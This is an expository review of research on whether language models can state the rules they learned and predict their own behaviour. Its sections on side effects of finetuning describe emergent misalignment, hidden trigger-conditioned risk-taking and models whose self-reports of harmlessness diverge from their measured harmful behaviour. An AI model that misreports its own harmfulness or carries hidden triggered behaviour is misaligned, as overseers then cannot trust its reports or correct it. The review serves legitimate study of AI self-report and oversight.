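The model never saw a definition. After training it, the researchers asked it questions such as "What function does gtipfi compute?", told it to reply with a line of code, and checked the code by running it on a range of inputs. The model could answer reliably only by combining many examples. Treutlein and colleagues think it unlikely that the model recalled the examples when asked and worked out the rule then. Their reason is that GPT-3.5 did worse when they put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of finetuning on them, at least when it could not write out its reasoning.

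GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but struggled with 3x + 2 and −5x + 3. Its results also differed widely between functions that look equally easy. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. In a second experiment, with inputs from −1999 to 1998, it could define functions with large constants, such as x + 883. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model had learned that x + 5 adds some small number but could not state the exact number, though they allow that the result may be noise.

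These scores compare the stated rule with the target rule. The researchers also tested the model's outputs on inputs from −199 to −98 and from 99 to 199, all but two outside the training range. They charted its accuracy for each function but did not check whether the functions it could define were the ones it extrapolated correctly. For example, if it defines a function as x + 14, it should answer 164 at x = 150.

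Treutlein and colleagues compared models' reports with their behaviour in a task about biased coins, where each training example gave the result of a single flip. For a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, every model learned to give heads a probability above 90%. A model that reported "80%" would therefore describe the coin correctly but not its own predictions. When the researchers rescored the models' written estimates against the probabilities the models had learned, GPT-4's scores rose and GPT-3.5's fell, a result they called inconclusive.

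### Naming a city and misplacing its neighbours

In another task, Treutlein and colleagues hid the identities of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos behind code names such as "City 50337". They then finetuned GPT-3.5 on questions about the distance and direction between each coded city and 500 known ones. Every known city was at least 2,000 km away, because close neighbours would have made the task too easy. The researchers also added up to 200 km of random error to each distance so that the model could not match it to a memorized figure. They repeated the training ten times with different code names, using about 25,000 examples each time.

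The models correctly named the city they had been learning about in 56% of their valid answers on average. They could also use this information to pick a common local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, giving the right answer a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

For new cities at least 2,000 km away, the models' distance estimates were off by about 283 km, and the errors were larger for closer cities. Someone told that City 50337 is Paris would expect the model to put Brussels about 260 km away, and would often be wrong. Treutlein and colleagues think the models had trouble producing distances shorter than those in training. If so, the models correctly stated what they had learned, but predictions based on that statement still failed outside the training range. The averages don't show how often the same model named a city correctly and misplaced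 its neighbours. GPT-4 was better at both naming cities and estimating distances, with an error of about 180 km for distant cities.

The 56% also depended on the choice of cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers attribute this to a preference for famous places from before finetuning, and they chose well-known cities to avoid the problem. A model's stated rule can therefore reflect its earlier preferences as well as the finetuning examples.

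### Following a rule without stating it

Earlier experiments had gone much worse. Sherburn and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 to label strings of words and kept only the ten kinds of rule that it followed perfectly on ordinary strings. After further finetuning on altered strings, it was more than 90% accurate on both ordinary and altered strings for all ten. When they then asked it to state the rule, it failed in all 200 tests, even though the prompt still contained 32 labelled strings, help that Treutlein and colleagues' models did not have.

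Training GPT-3 on correct explanations of the other rules hardly helped. It still never stated seven of the ten rules correctly, and it stated only one correctly more than 15% of the time. It did somewhat better when it only had to choose between two explanations, beating chance on six rules before this training and on nine afterwards.

GPT-3's labels also did not always follow the target rule. The researchers repeated the training without one kind of alteration, then tested the model on that kind. Accuracy stayed above 90% for all ten rules when the new alteration was an inserted instruction, but for only six when it was extra spaces and three when it was text formatting. Where accuracy was lower, predictions based on even a perfect statement of the target rule would have been wrong for a fair number of labels.

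Sherburn and colleagues did not finetune GPT-4, but it stated the rule 72% of the time on the three rules it had learned best from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 did so 7% of the time in the same test. The researchers think GPT-4's extra training in following instructions explains part of the gap. They did most of this work by mid-2023, and both models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

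A more recent model also followed a rule that it could not state when asked. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on 900 recipes in which a program replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. The training data never mentioned a ban. On 100 new dishes, the share of ingredient lists that left out all five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when asked which ingredients a traditional chef would use but it would avoid, the model named only 0.16 of the five on average, down from 0.48 before training.

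The model may have learned to avoid the words as well as the ingredients. When asked what a professional chef would use in a traditional version of a dish, it mentioned at least one of the five ingredients only 36% of the time, compared with 93% before finetuning. A model that rarely writes "garlic" in any context will have difficulty writing that it avoids garlic. Even after Agarwal added 20 examples of the correct self-description to the training data, the model named an average of only 0.16 of the five.

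Asking the model what it would cook with predicted its recipes much better. About 90% of its answers left out all five ingredients, as did about 94% of the recipes it wrote. If both figures cover the same dishes, the answer and the recipe both left out all five for at least 83% of them. Agarwal also reports that the model's answers matched its recipes for 87.8% of individual ingredients. That figure is harder to interpret because only 19% of recipes in the accompanying data lacked garlic, which is inconsistent with a model that almost always avoids it.

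Whether a model can state its rule can depend on how it was finetuned. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the functions and cities tasks on Google's Gemma 3 12B. They trained adapters, small sets of weights added to a network while its original weights stay fixed. The model could barely state what it had learned when they put adapters in every layer, but with an adapter in just one early layer it could identify 3x + 2, one of the functions GPT-3.5 had difficulty identifying. They suggest that the smaller change kept the model from fitting the training examples too closely.

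The successful adapters mostly worked by adding nearly the same list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the layer's output regardless of the text. Wang and colleagues could also train such a vector directly and add it only where the function's made-up name appeared. They propose that the vector links the name to a concept the model already has, so the model can do anything with the new name that it can do with the concept, including define it. This would help explain why a model can define a function after seeing only its outputs, but it gives less reason to expect a model to report a rule well when it has no existing concept for that rule.

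### Reporting learned decision weights

A definition is either right or wrong, but a report about how strongly various factors affect a decision can be partly right. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made with language models the comparison that Morris and colleagues made with people. They invented 100 characters, each facing one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was always shopping for a condo. The two options differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each character had five random weights between −100 and 100. If dᵢ is the difference between the options on attribute i, the character chose the first option whenever

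w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + w₅d₅ > 0.

The researchers finetuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used these choices to estimate the weights the models were actually using. The estimated weights correlated with the target weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

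Plunkett and colleagues compared the weights each model reported with the weights estimated from its new choices, so they tested whether the reports matched the model's behaviour rather than the target rule. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense cannot explain these correlations, because a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. When models without the finetuning reported weights for the same characters, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

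A correlation of about 0.5 is less useful for forecasting single choices than it may sound. Suppose the differences dᵢ are independent draws from the same bell curve. Two sets of weights that average about zero and correlate at r then pick the same option with a probability of roughly

1 − arccos(r)/π.

For r = 0.54 this is about 68%, where tossing a coin would give 50%.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, which by the same formula corresponds to agreement on about 77% of choices. For 100 new characters whose preferences they had never instilled, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. They leave open whether the models' reports drew on their internal processes or whether the models had separately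 learned what to say.

All of these reports still concerned weights in a choice between two options. Blandfort and Pawar found less transfer when they finetuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to make narrow predictions about themselves, but the gains did not carry over broadly, and the training also changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict.

### Describing a general disposition

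Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, asked models about broader tendencies they had learned by finetuning. The training data gave examples of a tendency, such as choosing risky options or writing insecure code, and the models could often name the tendency without having seen a description of it. In one task, a model learned to steer a conversation so that the other person said a particular word, such as "ring", and was then asked questions about what it was trying to do.

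Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change to a model that would produce such reports. They used a rank-1 adapter, the simplest kind, in a single layer. If the layer's original weights are W and its input is x, its output becomes

Wx + s(a · x)b,

where training sets the lists of numbers a and b, and s is a fixed scale. The adapter can therefore only push the output along one direction, b, by an amount that depends on the input. The table shows how often the models' answers correctly described the trained behaviour, compared with much larger adapters in every layer.

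| Trained behaviour | Rank-1 adapter, one layer | Larger adapters, every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% | 82% |
| Eliciting the word "ring" | 66% | 72% |
| Eliciting the word "spring" | 56% | 68% |

The researchers did not find a general ability of models to describe themselves. The directions for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, and using one in the other setting produced few correct descriptions.

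These scores measure whether a model named the behaviour that the researchers trained into it, not whether its description predicts new decisions. Many of the questions also allowed only one word or a number as an answer. A model that answers "risk" may well take a 50% chance of a large prize over a smaller certain one, since it practised such choices in training, but we can't infer from that word what it would do if the chance of winning were 2%.

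Conditional behaviour seems to be harder to report. Using another task from Betley and colleagues, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks when a trigger appeared in the prompt and avoid them otherwise. Gemma followed this rule almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but it answered questions about the hidden condition worse than the original model did. Betley and colleagues had obtained better reports in their own experiments. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, someone relying on Gemma's description of itself would not have learned what they needed to predict when it would take risks.

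### Side effects of finetuning

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the behaviour the model would later describe. Finetuning can also change behaviour in ways developers did not plan. For example, training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it harmful in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. If a model could report such changes, its developers would learn how it behaves in cases far from its training examples.

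*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested this with three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers finetuned some models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then tried to undo the effects by finetuning the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage the models rated themselves in several ways, such as choosing between "harmless" and "harmful". The researchers separately gave the models 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, dangerous advice and the like, and scored the worst of ten responses to each. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

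| Finetuning | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models scored near zero on measured harmfulness, and across all 15 models, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. This is fairly strong evidence that self-ratings can reflect behaviour outside the training examples, since wrong trivia answers don't mention insults or dangerous advice.

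The self-ratings were least reliable after the attempted repair, which trained the models on correct trivia answers. The largest trivia model returned to a low harmfulness score of 0.18, so the two smaller ones must have averaged about 0.56. Their self-ratings averaged at most about 0.21, since the average across all three models was 0.14. The repair had changed what these two models reported about themselves much more than how they behaved, and a developer who relied only on their self-ratings would have concluded that it had worked.

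Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied models that other people had finetuned for their own purposes. They measured how 213 finetuned versions of two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, each responded to 1,523 harmful requests. They then asked each version whether it had become safer, riskier or neither in areas such as cybercrime, compared with its original model. They graded the answers only against measured behaviour, because the finetuning often had no target rule about safety.

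Without further help, the models did worse than guessing. Yoshida and colleagues then trained adapters to make finetuned models report such changes, and tested the adapters on models and areas of safety left out of the training. The table gives the share of correct answers in that test.

| Method | Versions of Qwen3-14B | Versions of Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the finetuned model | 22.3% | 31.8% |
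| Guessing at random | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always giving the commonest answer from training | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Asking with the best adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The adapter clearly improved on the untrained reports, but for Gemma it barely did better than always giving the same answer. The question is also harder than the one Vaugrante and colleagues asked, because the model has to compare itself with an earlier version. A model might be able to describe roughly how it responds to requests for malware but not report whether that behavior has changed.

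Other groups have trained models to describe their learned behaviour in open-ended answers. Shenoy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Introspection Adapters* because they considered reports from models without such training unreliable. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested that method on seven behaviours they had hidden in models. It missed some entirely, and in those cases it consistently described behaviours the model did not have. Their own adapter, which also uses the model's finetuning data, detected all seven and made about half as many false reports. It succeeded even when the model had become broadly misaligned in a way the data alone did not predict.

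## Stating a rule from examples and applying it

When a model has examples in its prompt, the rule it states often disagrees with its answers to new inputs, even though, unlike a finetuned model, it can consult the examples for both tasks. This happens because predicting new outputs from examples, stating a rule that explains the examples, and following a rule that someone supplies are different abilities. A model may be good at one and poor at another, and the combination affects how well its stated rule predicts its answers.

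### The three abilities in older models

Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024), in *An Incomplete Loop*, tested the abilities separately on 40 linear functions, y = ax + b, with whole numbers a and b from −20 to 20. Each prompt gave five examples, though two are enough to find a function known to be linear. One of the functions, 20x − 13, gives 67 at x = 4 and 167 at x = 9. The output rises by 100 as x rises by 5, so the slope is 20 and the output at x = 15 is 287.

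GPT-4-turbo gave the right output for 30% of new inputs when it saw only examples, and for 96% when the prompt contained the true formula. The researchers also had each model propose five candidate formulas and kept the one that scored best. GPT-4-turbo's best formula was right so consistently that they could not calculate how stating the rule correctly related to predicting correctly. Its stated rules therefore described the target rule well but matched only about 30% of its direct answers.

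GPT-3.5-turbo stated the right formula less reliably, so Liu and colleagues could test whether its predictions were better when its stated formula was right. The correlation was essentially zero (0.0013), so a correct statement from this model was no reason to expect a correct answer. About a third of the test inputs would have fallen outside the range of their five examples, but the researchers did not score these separately, so we can't tell whether the mismatch was worse on those inputs.

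Giving models a rule did not always help this much. The researchers also asked models to translate between English and Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and most made little use of the word list and grammar sketch they were given. In a small invented language, GPT-4-turbo did better with its own rules than with the correct ones, even though some of its rules were wrong. A model's stated rules can evidently help it answer even when they describe the task inaccurately.

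*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared how well a model and a program applied the model's own rules. GPT-4 proposed rules for a similar invented language, a program checked them against the examples, and GPT-4 revised them where they failed. When a program applied the final rules to new sentences, it translated all of them correctly in more than 80% of the tasks. When GPT-4 applied the same rules, it translated all of them correctly in almost none of the tasks. Without stating any rules, GPT-4 translated 62% of the sentences correctly but never got every sentence in a task right.

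Qiu and colleagues also tested extrapolation to lists of numbers longer than those in the examples. GPT-4's direct answers became much less accurate on the longer lists, while its stated rules, run as programs, lost less accuracy. Running the rules therefore helps to solve the task, but correct rules mispredicted more of GPT-4's direct answers on the longer lists.

All these models are several generations old, so their scores don't indicate what current models can do. Newer models still show gaps between the three abilities, though usually on harder tasks.

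### Knowing the rule and failing to carry it out

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* includes an experiment in which the prompt gave the models a rule, so they did not have to find one. The rule was a procedure for adding two numbers: add the last digits and any carry, write down the resulting digit, remove the last digits and repeat. For 47 + 85, this means adding 7 and 5, writing 2 and carrying 1 in the first round, then adding 4, 8 and the carried 1 in the second. The models had to write out the state of the calculation at every round and then give the sum. The same procedure works for longer numbers but takes more rounds.

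Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero. Occasional slips could explain much of Qwen's decline. If mistakes are equally likely at every digit, a model that gets through five digits without a mistake 90% of the time will get through 35 with a probability of 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The same calculation gives 25% for Llama, so it must have had some other difficulty with long sums.

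The written calculations suggest that Qwen3-32B often did not rely on the procedure. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of every round. In the other 66, it wrote down at least one wrong step and still reached the right total, presumably by adding the numbers in some other way. Someone who assumed that the model adds by this procedure would have predicted those 66 answers correctly but misunderstood how the model reached them. If slips were the only problem, an observer could combine the rule with an error rate measured on short sums to estimate how often the model would fail on long ones, though not which ones it would get wrong.

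In a second experiment, the models wrote the rules themselves. The researchers gave each model 214 school mathematics problems and asked it to write each solution as a formula in letters. In one problem, a woman collects *a* eggs, eats *b*, bakes with *c* and sells the rest for *d* dollars each, so she earns (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. The model then had to apply its formula to a story with a different setting but the same structure. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 problems and applied it correctly to the new story in 181 of those cases. When the new story contained much larger numbers, it got only 90 of the 191 right, so its correct formulas predicted fewer than half of its answers.

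The researchers tested ten open models, none of them among today's strongest. Running code would prevent many of these errors, so anyone forecasting a model's behavior in a given situation would also need to know which tools it will have there.

Arithmetic slips are a less plausible explanation when the rule is a definition. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then had the models use the concepts they had defined correctly. In one example, GPT-4o explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates two rhymes, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and afterward acknowledged that it didn't.

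The models failed 40% of the time both when producing an example of a concept and when editing a text so that it did or didn't fit one. When judging whether a given example fit a concept, they were wrong about 27% of the time. The published failure rate for this task is 0.55 because it is scaled so that 1 equals random guessing, which is wrong half the time.

One objection is that stating a definition is weak evidence of understanding even in people, since a student can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues responded by also requiring several correct judgements before they credited a model with a concept. Models that met this stricter standard did only modestly better on further examples. Another objection is that the tasks may have been too hard even for people who knew the definitions. The researchers answered with examples of mistakes that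 they think no such person would make, but giving people the same test would have been more convincing.

They also devised an automatic measure, in which a model answers questions it wrote about a concept and then grades its own answers. The answer or the grade was wrong in about 31% of cases. This measure needs no human graders, but it mixes errors in answering with errors in grading. It also ranks models differently from a simpler check, in which a model writes an example of a concept and later judges whether the example fits. GPT-4o was the least consistent of nine models on the simpler check but better than average on the automatic measure, so the two probably don't measure the same trait.

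The more basic problem for forecasting is that the models did not work out the definitions from examples. They had most likely seen similar wording many times in training, as Nisbett and Wilson's stockbrokers had learned which indicators ought to matter. A correct definition of a slant rhyme shows that the model knows what people say about slant rhymes, but an outsider could have found the same definition in a dictionary. It is unlikely to help much in predicting the particular mistakes the model makes.

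### Succeeding without being able to state the rule

A model may also act as though it knows a rule that it cannot state. *HERO'S JOURNEY*, the text game in which a guardian's class and role determine what defeats it, allows for this because Zheng and colleagues scored stating the rule and playing the game separately. Another language model graded each stated rule from 0 to 2 against the target rule. The score for playing was the success rate multiplied by an efficiency of

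(n/t − 1) / (n − 1),

where t is the number of attempts the player needed and n is the number needed to try everything. A player who succeeds at once has an efficiency of 1, and one who tries every option has an efficiency of 0. If there are ten options, succeeding on the second attempt counts as 0.44.

Across six models and eight kinds of task, the scores for stating the rule and for playing had a rank correlation of 0.54. For people it was 0.85, although only seven took part. People who found the rule generally played well, unlike those who missed it. Among the models, the correlation was higher when the rule determined which object to buy (0.72) than when it determined which steps to take and in what order (0.36).

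These correlations compare average scores, and a generally better model tends to score higher on both measures, so they don't show how often a particular statement predicts a particular move. The same caution applies to *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which found that among four models that work with images, those that stated more accurate rules also gave more accurate answers. Training one of these models to state the rule before answering raised its average score from 50% to 72%. But training it to reason before answering, without any example of how to work out a rule, raised the score to 68%, so learning to state rules may account for only a small part of the gain.

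Despite the correlation in the game, some models scored close to zero for stating the rule but played reasonably well, and better than people who had failed to find it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash was the clearest case. These models may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words. Zheng and colleagues found signs that, on at least some tasks, the models were instead copying weapons from the records of earlier battles. If those records show only four different weapons and the right one is among them, a player who copies one at random will succeed a quarter of the time.

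One test varied how many records two models saw. On several tasks, their scores rose until there were enough records to determine the rule and then levelled off, as expected if the models were inferring it. On one task, scores peaked while the records were still insufficient and then fell, in line with the odds of succeeding by copying. In that case, the model had no unstated rule for an observer to ask about. An observer who credited it with the target rule because it played well would expect it to beat a guardian that can be beaten only with a weapon missing from the records, but copying could not achieve this.

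An observer can therefore infer little from a poor statement of the rule. The model may have learned the rule but failed to state it, or it may be succeeding by copying. Only tests where following the rule and copying lead to different moves can distinguish these cases.

The game also provides a more recent example of models knowing what to do and failing to do it. The researchers asked two models directly which object or steps a guardian required, then compared their accuracy with their scores for playing. GPT-5.4-mini scored 10 percentage points lower when playing than when answering on tasks about objects, and 27 points lower on tasks about steps. If anything, the comparison favours playing, because a player who starts with the wrong weapon can still earn partial credit. Qwen3.5-27B scored 20 points lower on objects when playing but 11 points higher on steps, where trying things out seems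 to have helped. A forecast based on what a model says it would do can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well it does over a series of moves.

### Stating a shortcut accurately

In all these cases, the researchers compared the stated rule with the right one. A stated rule that is wrong about the task can be more useful if the model follows it. The best evidence comes from ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a change and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, had three reasoning models write both a rule and an output grid for each of 480 test grids. The models received the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour.

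The researchers sorted the rules into three groups. Intended rules used the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, unintended rules fitted all the demonstrations in some other way, and wrong rules did not fit them. They also graded rules from an earlier study in which people solved the same puzzles, shown as pictures. The last three columns of the table give each kind of rule as a share of the correct outputs.

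| Solver | Correct outputs | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

OpenAI's o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did, but it stated an unintended or wrong rule for 27% of those grids. The human figures leave out about a fifth of the rules, which were missing or too unclear to grade. The earlier study also had not collected rules for incorrect grids. People might have used more shortcuts if they had seen digits instead of pictures. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this, but they mainly argue that a high score on the text version does not show that a model reasons with the intended ideas.

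Many of the shortcuts relied on the digits that the designers had arbitrarily assigned to colours. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the least frequent values, sort them and return the second smallest. For the row 2, 4, 7, both rules give 4. For the row 4, 2, 7, the intended rule gives 2, but Claude's still gives 4. Someone who saw only Claude's correct answer to the first row would expect it to get the second right too. If they had read its rule, they would expect it to answer 4, and could test this by swapping the first two colours.

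Reading o3's stated rule helps an observer predict whether its output will be correct. When the shares for correct and incorrect grids are combined, o3's output was correct 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. For Gemini the figures were 95% and 54%. Both kinds of rule fit every demonstration, so checking a rule against the demonstrations would not have shown whether it was the intended one. More than half of o3's incorrect grids came with an unintended rule of this kind. An observer who applied that rule to the new grid could have predicted many of these failures, and often the wrong grid itself.

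Such a forecast works only if the model's output follows its stated rule. Beger and colleagues checked this by hand and judged that the rule described the model's own grid, whether or not the grid was correct, in 98.1% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude. Most of the other studies don't make this comparison between stated rule and behaviour.

The stated rule was less informative when the models saw the puzzles as pictures. In that format, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid on only 29.2%, often because it misread the size of the grid or the position of an object. On about a fifth of all puzzles, it stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. The graders still judged that rule and grid matched 97.4% of the time, so they seem to have disregarded many errors that they attributed to poor vision. That may be fair to the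 model's reasoning, but someone using the stated rule to predict the exact grid would have been wrong more often than the 97.4% figure suggests.

A further experiment suggests that some newer models also depend on the digits. Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&" in the ARC puzzles on which ConceptARC is modelled. In two runs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% to 63% and from 81% to 67%. An observer could have predicted this kind of failure from a stated rule about the largest colour number, because the symbols have no numerical order. But the researchers did not collect GPT-5.2's rules, and the unfamiliar format may simply have been harder for the model to process.

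Rules and grids may have agreed so often partly because each model wrote both in a single response, with the rule first. The model may have followed a rule that it would not have used if nobody had asked for one. Its stated rule could also change between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids, its rule fell into the same group all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. On the other grids, it might state the intended rule in one run and a shortcut in another. A rule that accurately described one answer would then poorly predict the next, even for the same puzzle.

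Models are also inconsistent from one test grid to another within a puzzle. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles of the same type, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. The best open-weight model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. These two percentages would be equal if the model had either found the rule and applied it perfectly or failed every grid in the puzzle. It would have solved all ten grids in about 1% of the puzzles if it had an independent 63% chance of solving each one.

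On the remaining 70% of puzzles, Qwen3.5-27B got some grids right and others wrong, so even a perfect statement of the target rule could not have predicted all its answers. A shortcut that matches the target rule on some grids might predict them, and so might a rule combined with a record of which operations the model tends to get wrong. Mondorf and colleagues did not ask the models for rules, so their results cannot distinguish between these possibilities. They also found that a small network trained only on these puzzles solved all ten grids 2% of the time with three demonstrations per puzzle and 58% of the time with 24. At least for that network, many of the partial successes seem to have come from learning an incomplete rule or a shortcut, which more demonstrations helped to correct.

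## Where a model's statement about itself comes from

Suppose a developer finetunes a language model on the forty-one examples of the upside-down U, and the model learns to continue the curve in a straight line, so that it would answer 110 at x = 90. Without testing the model at that point, the developer asks it what it would answer. The reply could come from at least four sources, and the source determines when the reply is reliable.

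The model may infer its answer from the training examples, as any outsider could, if it retained enough of them to recognise the curve. It would then reply 77, which is wrong because the model does not extrapolate by the formula. Outside the training range, an answer inferred this way is right only if the model generalizes as a reader of the examples would expect.

A model may instead rely on a general theory of how AI systems behave, learned from texts about them. If the theory is that such systems continue curves in straight lines, the model will correctly reply 110, but a model with the same theory that continues curves differently would be wrong about itself.

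A model may also have stored a fact about itself during training. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers finetuned Qwen3-8B to give arbitrary first or second words in its responses to 500 ordinary questions. The model could then answer questions it had not been trained on, such as "What will my first word likely be?" A stored fact helps only in the cases it covers, and it goes out of date if further training changes the behaviour.

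Finally, the model may have access to the process that produces its answers. It could then work out what it would answer at 90, and its reply would stay correct even if the model were unusual or its behaviour had just changed.

Three of these sources can produce the reply 110, so a correct reply is not enough to identify its source. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give two examples from Google's Gemini. After writing a poem about elephants, Gemini said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They attribute this to imitation of human writers. In the other, Gemini correctly inferred from the consistency of its replies that its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as minimal introspection because the temperature had caused the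 consistency. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) is stricter, requiring a model to judge its own state better than another model can from the same prompt and output.

### Predicting itself better than another model can

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) made the first strong case that language models meet this stricter standard and have privileged access to their own behaviour. The researchers asked models how they would respond to a prompt, for example what the second character of their output would be, and then ran the prompt to check. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers finetuned each model on 30,000 such questions about itself and tested it on tasks left out of the training. They also trained other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. If a model's predictions about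 itself drew only on such examples, the other models should have predicted its behaviour equally well.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Its own predictions | The other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% correct | 31.8% correct (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% correct | 36.6% correct (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model could, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. More data did not help either. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. But the models' ability to predict themselves depended on training. Before training, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 32.6% of the time, about as often as it would have by always giving the most common answer. Even after training, GPT-3.5 predicted itself less than one percentage point more accurately than other models predicted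 it.

A second experiment tested whether the models were recalling stored facts. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and finetuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it anything about itself. On new prompts where this changed its behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that was only recalling its earlier behaviour should have shown the opposite pattern. The gap varied between questions. Predictions about whether the model's choice fitted an ethical stance, such as seeking wealth, matched the new behaviour 76% of the time and the old behaviour 24% of the time. For the second character of its output, the figures were closer, at 33.8% and 23.7%.

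They suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". If so, the limits of the training range would matter little, because a model asked to predict its answer at x = 90 would carry out the same computation it uses to answer there. A person who works as EXAM describes could similarly forecast an answer without having a rule to report.

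However, self-simulation would not by itself give the model a rule, and it seems to work only for short outputs. The trained models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. The training also did not consistently improve their results on less closely related tests of self-knowledge. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Laine and colleagues in which models had to predict which of two equally applicable decision rules they would use. This task is closer to stating a rule, and every model did only slightly better than chance.

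### Similarity as an alternative explanation

A model may predict itself well simply because no other model is as similar to it. Binder and colleagues compared different models, such as GPT-4o and Llama, so their experiment could not rule out this explanation. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models, including near-identical versions that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

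A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so researchers can measure its preference between two sentences without asking it anything. For sentences S₁ and S₂, the direct preference is

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

Song and colleagues also asked each model which sentence was better or more grammatical, and measured how strongly it favoured each reply. They then correlated the replies of every model A with the direct preferences of every model B, including A itself. In simplified form, their test was

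correlation = a + b × (similarity of A and B) + c × (1 if A and B are the same model, otherwise 0).

If models have privileged access, c should be positive. Song and colleagues found that similar models predicted each other better, but that a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. Even within one model, the correlations for grammar never exceeded 0.25, although the models judged the sentences accurately by both methods. A second experiment asked which of two words better continued a text. Some of the texts were nonsense or random strings of words, so that shared knowledge of the right answer could not explain agreement between models. This experiment also found no extra advantage for a model predicting itself.

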